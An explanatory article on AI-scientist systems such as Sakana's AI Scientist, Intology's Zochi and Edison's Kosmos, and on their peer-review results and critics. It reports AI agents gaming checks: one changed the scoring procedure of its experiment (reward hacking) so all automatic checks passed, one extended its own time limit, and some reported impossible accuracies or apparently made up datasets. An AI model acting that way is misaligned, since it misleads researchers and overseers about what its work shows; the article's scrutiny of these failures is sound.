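# The automated-science movement: AI Scientist projects and their critics

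## Sakana AI's AI Scientist: how it works and how good its research is

An AI scientist is a computer system that carries out most or all steps of a research project by itself, from choosing a question to running the experiments and writing the paper. Several companies and laboratories have built such systems since 2024. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist, and Intology built Zochi; both systems write machine-learning papers. FutureHouse and its spin-out Edison Scientific work on biology. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has applied the idea to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Some builders hope these systems will do more than produce papers faster. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia (UBC),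 who helped design The AI Scientist, envisions whole communities of AI agents that build on their own discoveries.

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

Machine-learning researchers often post a new paper online as a preprint, which needs nobody's approval. Getting it accepted at a conference is harder. Several specialists read and score the paper (peer review), and a senior reviewer called an area chair weighs their reports. Conferences also host workshops, which are side events with a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference.

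### From idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist works only on machine learning, where the experiments run entirely on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a pipeline with four phases. The user names a subfield, and a language model proposes research directions, each with a title, a reason it might be interesting and a plan for testing it. The program searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of scientific papers, and discards any idea that is too similar to published work. It then runs the experiments and keeps notes on the results. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference paper template section by section, searching Semantic Scholar again for papers to cite. Finally, a separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the manuscript.

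The system has two versions, which differ mainly in how they run experiments. The template-based version, which Sakana released in 2024, starts with a human-supplied program that performs a simple training run, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare's works. The system plans up to five experiments and runs them one after another, using a coding assistant called Aider to change the code. When a run crashes, Aider receives the error message and has up to four attempts to fix the problem.

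Sakana AI put the cost at about $15 per paper when it announced this version. The company also said the system could implement its own ideas incorrectly, compare them unfairly with existing methods, and misjudge which of two numbers was larger. In one run, the experiments hit their time limit, and the system edited its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

The template-free version writes its experiment code from scratch and explores many variants in a tree search. Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its script, results and plots. If the script crashes, the program marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and the node is also marked as buggy if it finds a problem such as a missing legend or a misleading chart. The search then extends several nodes in parallel. Sometimes it picks a buggy node and tries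 to fix it. Otherwise it picks a non-buggy node that a language model rates as promising and tries to improve it.

This search has four stages. The first aims only to produce a working basic program. The second tunes the training settings until results are stable on at least two datasets. The third carries out the research plan itself, and the fourth removes components one by one to see which of them matter, a process called ablation. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. A full run takes from several hours to more than 15.

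With the tree search, the system no longer has to work from variations on somebody else's code, but language models make more of the decisions. They judge which experiment looks best, whether a plot is clear, and whether the paper is any good. Picking the best of many runs also favours lucky ones, though the system partly guards against this by repeating some experiments with different random seeds. Lu and colleagues report naive ideas, faulty implementations, weak methodological rigour and inaccurate citations among the common failures.

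### The Automated Reviewer

Human reviewers are too slow and too few to grade machine-written papers in bulk, so the team built the Automated Reviewer. It uses a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, that follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The model writes five separate reviews of a manuscript, then acts as area chair and merges them into one set of scores and a decision to accept or reject.

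Lu and colleagues tested it on papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its decisions. One batch dated from 2025, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The human benchmark came from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, in which organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The benchmark treats one committee's decisions as correct and measures how well the other committee's decisions match them.

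| | Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Rejected papers that it accepts | 17 in 100 | 52 in 100 |
| Accepted papers that it rejects | 52 in 100 | 17 in 100 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. These shares are 0.48 and 0.83 for the human committee and 0.83 and 0.48 for the Automated Reviewer, so their balanced accuracy is the same even though they make different errors. Human committees reject about half of the papers that another committee would accept, but accept few that it would reject. The Automated Reviewer rejects few of the accepted papers, but accepts about half of the rejected ones.

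The main conference at ICLR 2025 accepted 32% of submissions. Out of 100 papers at that rate, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62, including 35 that the conference had rejected. A human committee with the NeurIPS error rates would accept about 27, including 12 that the conference had rejected.

Sakana AI also cites the F1 score, on which the Automated Reviewer beats the human reviewers. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right with the share of acceptable papers the reviewer finds. But F1 also rises with the proportion of acceptable papers in the sample, which was about 44% for ICLR and 27% for NeurIPS. With the same error rates, the Automated Reviewer would have an F1 of about 0.51 on the NeurIPS mix, close to the human 0.49. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two sets of papers are different.

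The reviewer's leniency is partly due to the wording of its instructions. When the team told it to reject in cases of doubt, wrongful acceptances fell from 45 to 18 in 100 and wrongful rejections rose from 15 to 41. This pattern is close to that of human reviewers, and balanced accuracy hardly changed. The final version omits the instruction.

The most ambitious claim in the *Nature* article is that The AI Scientist's papers get better as the underlying language models do. The team ran The AI Scientist with a range of models released between 2023 and 2025 and had the Automated Reviewer score the resulting papers. Scores rose with release date, which accounted for about half of their variation. Sakana AI calls this a "scaling law" and infers that future versions will be substantially more capable.

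The automated reviewer would distort the trend if it scored newer models higher for reasons other than the quality of their research. Being equally lenient to every paper would raise all the scores but leave the slope unchanged. Newer models write more fluently and make tidier plots, and a program that passes half of the rejected papers may well be rewarding that. Averaging over more papers would not remove such a bias. Each point on the graph also averages only three or six papers.

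So the trend is decent evidence that newer models produce manuscripts that look more like accepted ones, but weaker evidence that the research in them is sounder. The leniency more directly weakens a second claim, that papers from recent models come close to the bar for workshops, because that claim depends on how high the scores are, not just on whether they rise. Human reviewers have tested the level of this system's papers only once, when one of three manuscripts scored above the acceptance threshold of a 2025 ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions.

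### An outside test of the 2024 version

The Automated Reviewer reads only the finished manuscript. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, also checked the code and experiments behind the manuscripts. They used the template-based version from 2024, running on GPT-4o, and gave it the modest task of reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. An undergraduate wrote the template, a simple recommendation algorithm that learns from a standard set of film ratings. The team supplied two seed ideas, and the system generated ten more.

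Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system often cycled through flawed versions of the same code until its attempts ran out. When the code did run, the changes to the template were small. The first round of edits made it about 8% longer on average, and later rounds added very little.

The novelty check did worse, rating all twelve ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known technique in which a model learns from small groups of examples at a time. One of the seed ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a cheaper way to test models that Beel's group had already published papers on. Although Semantic Scholar listed those papers under that exact name, the system labelled the idea novel and did not cite them in its manuscript. Beel and colleagues attribute this to the system's search, which matches keywords and does little to connect what it finds.

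Another experiment on the same idea was meant to compare several values of a setting, but the code left the setting at 2 throughout and never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The manuscript then claimed that e-fold performed better, which is impossible by design because e-fold only reduces computation. Four of the seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, and placeholder text remained where a conclusion should have been.

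The built-in reviewer at that time rejected all seven manuscripts. Some of its reasons were fair, such as the reliance on a single small dataset, but it missed the flawed results and the missing sections. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted one that the conference had rejected. Ten papers are a small sample, but one version of the reviewer was far too strict in this test and another is far too lenient in the *Nature* article, which is a reason to be cautious about treating its scores as a consistent measure of quality.

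Sakana's cost claim held up better. Model fees came to $42, or $6 per manuscript, and each manuscript took about three and a half hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compare the output to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but call the speed and price remarkable. They expect later systems to overcome most of the faults.

Their study covers one field, one dataset and one template, with a language model from May 2024. It doesn't show how good the later, template-free version is, because that version writes its own code, tries several datasets and checks its plots. The novelty problem may be more likely to apply to the later version, which also relies on literature searches to tell new ideas from old ones.

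### The Agentic Scientist

In October 2026 Sakana published a successor. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) write that the earlier approach was held back by the limited "ideation radius" of fully autonomous research agents, meaning roughly that their ideas stay close to the starting point. The agents tend to improve their score in small steps, which makes them behave like expensive tools for tuning settings. The new system can run alone or let human researchers steer it. Lange and colleagues suggest using autonomous runs to screen many directions cheaply, then having people turn the best ones into verified results.

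A project begins with a task specification, which contains a starting program, a program that scores attempts to improve it, and the rules those attempts must follow. Several agents then work in parallel and share what they learn. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a rubric listing the conditions a valid test must meet. This agent may not run anything. A second agent carries out the plan and must show that each condition holds. An attempt that fails the rubric does not count as completing the plan, even if it scores high.

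The writing stage has further checks. The agent that drafts the paper must link each claim to the result behind it. A separate audit agent compares the text with a read-only copy of the data and flags mismatched numbers and overstated conclusions. If the draft fails, it goes back for repair. The 2024 version had no equivalent checks, and invented numbers like those Beel's team found are an obvious target for them.

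Rubrics catch only the problems their writers anticipated, though. In one case study, the agent had to improve the training of a language model on mathematics problems. With one combination of model and coding tool, it changed the scoring procedure in two of three runs, for example by letting the trained model answer several times and taking the majority vote. This raised accuracy without improving the training. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture is called reward hacking. No rubric required the scoring to stay fixed, so every automatic check passed, and the researchers found the problem only when they went through the programs by hand.

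In legitimate runs on the same task, the best program raised accuracy on held-out test problems from 47.8% to 68.0%. Results like this feed the fear that AI will speed up its own development. The ideas were not new, however. The system had picked out recent techniques from the literature, re-implemented them and found a combination that worked. This is useful engineering, but it fits the complaint about ideation radius.

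The steered mode produced the project's one externally reviewed paper, which is about Error Diffusion, an old and little-used way to train neural networks. The standard method, backpropagation, works out each layer's share of the error by going backwards through the network, whereas Error Diffusion broadcasts one error signal to all the units. The human researchers chose this direction, the benchmarks and the first rubrics, one of which forbade any hidden use of backpropagation. A development version of the system, working within those limits, extended the method from two categories to many, and the extended method reached 96.7% accuracy on a standard test of handwritten digits. The researchers then moved the work to simulated control tasks, where the system adapted the method again.

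Before submission they checked the code, the figures and every reference, and added statistical analyses. They changed a claim that the new method significantly exceeded the standard one to say that the two performed on par. They removed several citations that did not support the sentences citing them, and added important ones that the draft had left out, including the original work on Error Diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page. They inserted text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk in its main programme, with reviews of strong accept, weak accept and weak reject.

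That is a higher bar than a workshop, and the system evidently did much of the work. But the reviewers accepted a corrected version of the paper. The draft overstated a main result and failed to credit the founding work in its subject, which the claim audits are supposed to prevent. The team used a development version of the system, so the final one may do better. A single paper also can't show what the same researchers would have managed without the system.

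For a broader test, Lange and colleagues ran the system by itself on five research tasks, using 14 combinations of language model and coding tool on each, for 70 runs in all. Each run produced a manuscript, which the Automated Reviewer scored. Every task had a measurable goal, and runs that achieved more tended to get higher scores. After ranking the runs within each task, the team found a correlation of 0.44 between scores and measured results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was positive on four tasks and close to zero on the fifth.

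A correlation of 0.44 means that measured performance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in reviewer rankings. This gives some support to the earlier claim about better models, since the scores partly track measured performance and newer models again tended to score higher. The rest of the variation could reflect the quality of the analysis and writing, noise, or a bias toward polish. The manuscripts also report their own results, so part of the correlation may come from the reviewer giving better marks to manuscripts with bigger numbers. Lange and colleagues treat the score as a proxy and warn that systems could learn to exploit it. They regard human peer review as the most direct test of scientific merit, and only the Error Diffusion paper, of all the project's manuscripts, went through it.

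## AI-written papers in peer review: the AI Scientist, Carl and Zochi

Human reviewers had judged papers from Sakana AI once before the Error Diffusion paper. In early 2025 the company sent three manuscripts by the template-free AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop. ICLR workshops also accepted papers by Carl, a system from the start-up Autoscience Institute, and by Intology's Zochi. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, later accepted a paper by Zochi for its main proceedings. Each company presented its acceptance as a first of some kind, and some academics accused the companies of using volunteer reviewers for publicity.

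### The ICLR workshop experiment

The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invites studies of where deep learning falls short, including promising ideas that didn't work. Sakana's team got permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and UBC's research ethics board. After talking to the organisers, the team settled on three papers to avoid overloading the reviewers. The reviewers knew that a few of the 43 papers under review came from an AI, but not which ones.

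The system received the workshop's broad theme and did the research and writing itself, but people chose which outputs to keep at each stage. For the final selection, they looked for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and did what the idea required, and correct formatting. They did not edit the text. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have written the same three papers along with others. But somebody would still have had to find those three, and checking that code matches an idea is skilled work. The 2024 version often failed on this point in Beel's test.

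One of the papers proposed a training method meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways, and reported that the method ran into obstacles. The reviewers gave the paper 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored below the acceptance threshold. The team then withdrew all three, as planned, because researchers have not yet agreed on standards for publishing AI-written papers.

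Because of the withdrawal, the organisers skipped the meta-review, where they make the final decision. Sakana AI acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that point. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

The team also reviewed the papers itself and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop but none met the standards of the main conference. The faults included a citation that credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

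### How much one acceptance proves

If three papers each have a 70% chance of acceptance, the workshop's overall rate, the expected number of acceptances is 2.1 and the chance of at least one is 97% (1 − 0.3³). Even if the papers were so weak that each had only a 20% chance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 49%. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of whether the author is average or poor. It also doesn't prove that the papers were below average, since an average author would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time.

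Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes the same point in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Schneider thinks a mediocre graduate student could easily get one paper in three into a venue like this. Clune calls the papers "okay but not great".

The reviewers' scores are more informative than the acceptance, because all three reviewers independently recommended the paper. Clune estimates that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140. Schneider says a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

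### Carl

Autoscience announced Carl in March 2025. AI News (2025) lists what people contributed. They told Carl whether to continue or stop at certain stages, to avoid wasting computing power. They corrected citations and formatting by hand, and copied text between Carl and models it could not call directly. For the first paper, they also helped write the related work section and polished the language. Before submission, they reran the experiments, reviewed the code and checked whether the ideas were new.

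ICLR workshops accepted three of Carl's four papers. Buntz (2025) reports in *R&D World* that Autoscience compared this with Sakana's one acceptance in three. The company added that Carl's papers had passed a meta-review and that it had not picked a niche venue for negative results.

But Carl's first papers went to the Tiny Papers track. In a footnote about an unnamed group that appears to be Autoscience, Sakana AI writes that this track had lower requirements than most ICLR workshops. It adds that the reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the track accepted the papers anyway because it aims to be inclusive. If that is right, Carl had a higher acceptance rate than The AI Scientist but worse reviews. Both companies have an interest in how their systems compare.

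In April 2025 Autoscience reported that an ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl, and that humans had edited only the citations and formatting. The paper is about predicting whether a language model will refuse a request. A simple classifier using the model's internal representations of the first pieces of text predicted refusals with 93.1% accuracy.

### Zochi

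Zochi's ACL paper, on weaknesses in chatbot safeguards, is the strongest of these results. The main conference had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, and Intology submitted only one paper. It received a meta-review score of 4, which Intology says placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

Intology calls Zochi the first PhD-level agent and says it passed review "independently", but people chose the general topic, made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed small writing errors. They also verified all the results and code before submission, and wrote the replies to the reviewers without using Zochi. Reviewers can change their scores after reading such replies, so the people who wrote them may deserve some of the credit for the final score.

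The paper also had a head start, since ICLR workshops had already accepted a preliminary version. Intology chose to submit it because the company considered the work valuable enough, but its announcement doesn't say how many other projects Zochi had completed. One acceptance at ACL shows that the system can produce a good paper with this much help, but not how often it can do so.

In November 2025, Intology made a larger claim, introducing Locus as "the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI R&D" (Intology, 2025). The evidence is its results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which Locus and human experts had the same resources. Each task comes with a fixed measure to improve, so a high score doesn't show that a system can choose a worthwhile question or tell when a result is worth publishing.

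Peter Kirgis of Princeton University and colleagues tested AI agents on more open-ended research in July 2026, in a study that MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what counts as publishable, were bad at abandoning failed approaches, and drifted from their instructions.

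The sample is small, with five runs on two questions, and people who have spent months on a problem may judge a newcomer's answer harshly. The team also acknowledges that it has publicly expressed doubts about rapidly self-improving AI. Still, its results are compatible with Zochi's success. Kirgis's agents had to work on questions somebody else had chosen, and the researchers graded all the results. Zochi could look for a problem that suited its abilities, and Intology could decide whether to submit the result.

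### Unpaid reviewers

Reviewers volunteer their time to help other researchers, who do the same for them. A company that submits AI-written papers also gets a free test of its product and can advertise the result. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building". Intology invited readers to sign up for a trial of Zochi in the same post that announced the ACL acceptance.

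Cowan defends the papers by arguing that they also contribute to science. Autoscience argues that legitimate results belong in the public record whatever their source, but it also wants readers to be able to tell AI work from human work. It withdrew Carl's first papers from the workshops to give organisers time to set rules.

The companies differed in what they told reviewers. Carl's reviewers did not know that an AI had written the papers, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Double-blind review hides authors' names, but reviewers normally assume that the authors are people. Sakana AI is concerned that under full disclosure, reviewers might mark down a paper because an AI wrote it. Its experiment was a reasonable compromise, since reviewers knew that the pool included AI papers but not which ones they were, though this may have made them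 more suspicious of the human authors too.

Withdrawing a paper keeps it out of the published record, but reviewers have still spent time on it. This is a minor problem when there are three papers and the organisers have consented. It is more serious when a company doesn't ask first, and would be more serious still if many companies submitted papers without asking.

### More papers than people can read

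Cowan says Autoscience sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read, and he hopes to run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the Sakana team's abstract for the ICLR workshop, admits that verifying AI outputs takes a lot of time.

Conferences are already struggling with the number of submissions. ICLR 2026 attracted about 19,500 papers, which needed about 75,800 reviews. At Clune's estimate of $140 per paper, doubling the submissions with AI-written papers would cost about $2.7 million.

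Few authors seem to have submitted fully AI-written papers so far. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) recounts that Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected an AI had written some reviews of a paper he had submitted. The detection company Pangram then scanned the conference's submissions and reviews. According to daily.dev's summary of a *Nature* report, it classed about 1% of the papers, roughly 195, as fully AI-generated. Another 9% or so contained more than half AI-generated text. Pangram classed 21% of the reviews, about 15,900, as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so these figures are estimates, but they suggest that AI did a larger share of the reviewing than of the writing.

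ICLR responded by running two detectors on every review. When both flagged a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers alerted the area chair, who could consider this when judging the review's quality.

Aaron Schein, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, helped organise the workshop that reviewed Sakana's papers. He doesn't think anyone can take the technology back, and he told Scientific American that it "is only going to get better." That is a good reason to plan ahead, but it doesn't excuse companies that submit papers without asking.

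One plan is to give AI-written papers their own venue. In October 2025, James Zou at Stanford and colleagues held Agents4Science, an online conference for papers in any field on which AI had done most of the work. Its organisers describe it in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* as a low-risk place to develop norms. Authors had to disclose how people and AI had divided the work, and the organisers published the AI reviewers' prompts and reviews. The conference accepted 48 of 314 submissions, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. Three language models reviewed each complete submission, and human experts read only the 79 highest-scoring ones.

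This solves the problem of consent and saves human reviewers a lot of work. It also relies on AI reviewers to decide which papers people see, and Sakana's Automated Reviewer shows how lenient such programs can be. In Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems as authors* (2025), Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called the idea "at best, an amusing curiosity". A separate venue also can't give companies the direct comparison with human researchers that they get from ICLR or ACL.

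### Ideas without credit

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for plagiarised ideas in AI-generated research. They asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled the ideas in 50 AI-generated research documents, including ten papers by The AI Scientist. Earlier studies had instead asked experts to rate how novel such ideas seemed.

The experts found that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the original authors confirmed these cases. The figure rises to 36% if cases that nobody could confirm are included. The experts flagged three of the ten AI Scientist papers. Automated plagiarism detectors were bad at catching copied ideas that had been reworded.

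Sakana's team replied that many of the missing citations were the kind human authors often omit, according to Beel's Intelligent Systems Group (2025). We can't tell from the study how much worse AI is than people, because the experts looked only at AI-generated work, as Pruthi notes in slides about it. They also knew what they were looking for, and a similar search through human papers would surely turn up some copying. But Sakana's reply doesn't fit the worst cases well, because a paper whose method matches an earlier one step by step has a bigger problem than a missing citation. A human author who knowingly copied a method this way would face a charge of misconduct.

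The study won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025, the conference that accepted Zochi's paper. Although its findings don't show that Zochi copied anything, they suggest that a company should search hard for earlier versions of an idea before submitting a paper, since conference reviewers rarely have time to.

### Who answers for errors

Unlike a human researcher, an AI system has no job or reputation to lose if it publishes false results, so someone else has to take responsibility for its work. Intology lists only people as authors, credits the AI in the acknowledgements, and makes the human authors responsible for checking the work.

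ICLR adopted a similar principle for 2026. Authors must disclose any use of language models and take responsibility for the output. They may not fabricate data or make misleading claims, with or without AI. The organisers took action over papers with invented references. The main conference also bans papers written purely by AI, according to Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026. But Sui told Scientific American that conferences and journals usually can't detect AI-written work reliably. The ban therefore depends largely on authors' honesty.

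Even an honest author can miss errors that don't show in the manuscript. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues gave the template-free AI Scientist a task with data deliberately made too noisy for perfect accuracy. According to Undark, the system still reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%. The AI Scientist and a second system, Agent Laboratory, also seem to have sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed it, and written that they had used the original.

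Shah wants journals and conferences to inspect the code and logs of each AI research project as well as the paper. This would catch faults that ordinary peer review misses, but also give reviewers more to do. Software could do part of the work. Shah's team has developed an algorithm that looks for signs of trouble, such as testing a method on several datasets and reporting only those with favourable results.

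## FutureHouse and Edison Scientific: claims of discovery in biology

Code and logs can show whether an AI scientist really ran a machine-learning experiment. Many claims in biology also need a laboratory test, and people still do most of the testing. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biology with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution at once and at almost no cost. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and each may answer only part of the question.

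Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, in 2023 to automate biology. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, provides most of its money. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) recall expecting that even semi-autonomous research agents would take ten years to build. After two years they thought their goal was "immediately within reach". In November 2025 they launched a company, Edison Scientific, to sell the technology. Executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had already shown interest, and the founders didn't want to spend charitable funds on payment systems and customer support. They planned to run both organisations for the time being, with controls on conflicts of interest.

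Edison Scientific has since raised $70 million in a round led by Spark Capital and Triatomic Capital. Rodriques's *Building AI-Native Biopharma* announced a partnership with the drug company Incyte in May 2026. A month later, Edison made an agreement with Population Health Partners, which starts biotech companies. In *Creating novel biotechs focused on population scale diseases*, Edison promises to use its main system, Kosmos, throughout that process. Kosmos's mistakes could therefore affect which medicines companies try to develop.

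### From Robin to Kosmos

FutureHouse's earlier system, Robin, alternated between searching the literature and analysing data. It proposed a drug candidate for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease, and people did the laboratory experiments. FutureHouse designed Robin mainly to find treatments, and its agents shared little information with one another.

Kosmos covers more fields and runs for longer. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that a scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, such as finding out why cooling protects the brains of mice. Kosmos then works in cycles. In each cycle, agents carry out up to ten tasks in parallel, with some writing and running analysis code and others finding and reading papers. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared record, called a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. One agent's result can therefore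 lead another to test a rival explanation.

A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, the agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. Every statement in them links to a paper or to the notebook containing the analysis. These links make the reports much easier to check, but readers still have to judge whether the analysis supports each statement.

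FutureHouse's own standard requires an AI scientist to conduct experiments too. Kosmos doesn't meet it, because it can only analyse data that people have already collected.

### How accurate the reports are

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked scientists to check them without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

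They supported 79.4% of the statements overall. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. The percentages imply that they supported 11 of only 19 interpretations, so the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 36% to 77%. Still, this rate matters most to someone deciding what to do next, because a report's main conclusions are usually interpretations.

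If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.794⁵, or about 32%. In practice the errors probably cluster, because one bad analysis can make several statements wrong. For the same overall error rate, clustering raises the chance that all five are right. But if one of the five is an interpretation, that chance can't exceed 57.9%, the accuracy rate for interpretations.

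In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) admit that the system often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. They often run it several times on the same objective to see which directions it takes. This is cheap at the launch price of $200 a run, but someone has to pick out the valuable results.

### Six months of work in a day

FutureHouse says on its website that its AI scientist can do in one day what human scientists do in six months. The six-month figure comes from a survey of seven scientists who had given Edison research objectives. After seeing the results of a 20-cycle run, they estimated how long they would have taken to reach the same findings. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 months.

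Rodriques and Hinks say the result shocked them and that such estimates are "intrinsically suspect", so they offer two checks. The first estimates how long a person would need to do the work in an average run. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each would take 375 hours, and doing 166 data analyses at two hours each would take 332, for a total of 707 hours, or about 4.1 months of full-time work. However, this assumes that everything Kosmos did was worth doing. An expert would know which papers to skip and might see early that an analysis was unlikely to produce anything useful.

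The other check uses three findings that people had made before Kosmos reproduced them. Each originally took about four months. Rodriques and Hinks consider this check more objective than the survey, though they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding. If the four months include collecting the data, the comparison also overstates how much work Kosmos did, because Kosmos was given the data.

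None of these estimates subtracts the time needed to check the output. Kosmos may well save months on some projects, but about one in five of its statements is wrong, so checking them could take up a good part of the time saved.

Edison also reports a scaling law, in which the estimated time a human would need to do the same work rises steadily with the length of the run. The estimate roughly doubled as the number of cycles quadrupled from 5 to 20. Rodriques and Hinks suspect that much longer runs would eventually become less valuable because Kosmos would pursue more spurious correlations.

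### The seven discoveries

Edison launched Kosmos with seven claimed discoveries. Three reproduce earlier human findings, and the company describes the other four as new contributions to science.

| Subject | Finding | What Kosmos added |
|---|---|---|
| Brain cooling | Cooling the brains of mice mainly alters their handling of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Reproduced a finding that was unpublished at the time |
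| Solar cells | Humidity during heating is the main factor in the efficiency of perovskite cells | Reproduced a preprint that came out after the models' training data ended |
| Neural wiring | The same mathematical rules describe connections between neurons in different species | Reproduced a preprint that came out before the training data ended |
| Heart disease | High blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle | Human evidence for an effect documented in mice |
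| Diabetes | A genetic variant may lower the risk of type 2 diabetes through a particular molecular mechanism | A proposed mechanism |
| Alzheimer's disease | Protein data can show the order of events leading to a build-up of the protein tau | A new method of analysis |
| Brain ageing | Neurons that are vulnerable to Alzheimer's make less of certain protective proteins with age | A new finding, with some support in human data |

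The brain-cooling study is a good test of reproduction because the original work was unpublished. Kosmos received the human team's measurements, and its estimates for the 15 substances that changed most were almost identical to the team's, which is unsurprising when two analyses use the same data. More impressively, Kosmos also reached the team's explanation that the cooled brain recycles nucleotides to save energy.

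Kosmos then tried to rule out the possibility that the brain was making new nucleotides instead. But the dataset recorded only the amounts present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making them. Mitchener and colleagues accept that this part of the conclusion isn't definitive. The analysis was sound but the interpretation was overconfident, which fits the lower accuracy of interpretations in the evaluation.

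Only one of the four "new" contributions is a discovery that Mitchener and colleagues say no human had made before. They classify two of the others as additional support for existing discoveries and one as a new method.

Whether the SOD2 finding counts as a discovery depends on the definition. Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment. If people with variants that raise SOD2 levels also have less scarring of the heart, SOD2 may be protecting it. The argument fails if the variants affect the heart in some other way. Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that earlier work had documented SOD2's role in mice. Kosmos therefore added statistical evidence that the effect also occurs in humans, which is useful but less than "discovery" suggests.

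The brain-ageing result has a better claim to be called a discovery. Flippases are proteins that help keep a certain fatty molecule on the inside of a cell's membrane. On the outside, this molecule acts as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells. Kosmos found that in mice, neurons in a region that Alzheimer's affects early make less flippase with age, and suggested that immune cells then destroy these neurons. Edison's researchers found a similar decline in data from people at an early stage of the disease. This supports the finding that flippase declines, but doesn't show that immune cells destroy the neurons. Edison was testing the finding in the laboratory when it launched Kosmos.

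### An outside test in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested Kosmos on three public datasets about the effects of radiation. For each claim that certain genes predict an outcome, they checked whether randomly chosen genes would predict it just as well.

They judged one claim false. Kosmos had proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps prevent cancer. In the data the relationship was weak and ran the other way, and 76% of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong. But there were only four cell lines, and with four data points even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 8% of the time. It would be fairer to call the claim unsupported than false, but Kosmos had no good reason to present it as a finding.

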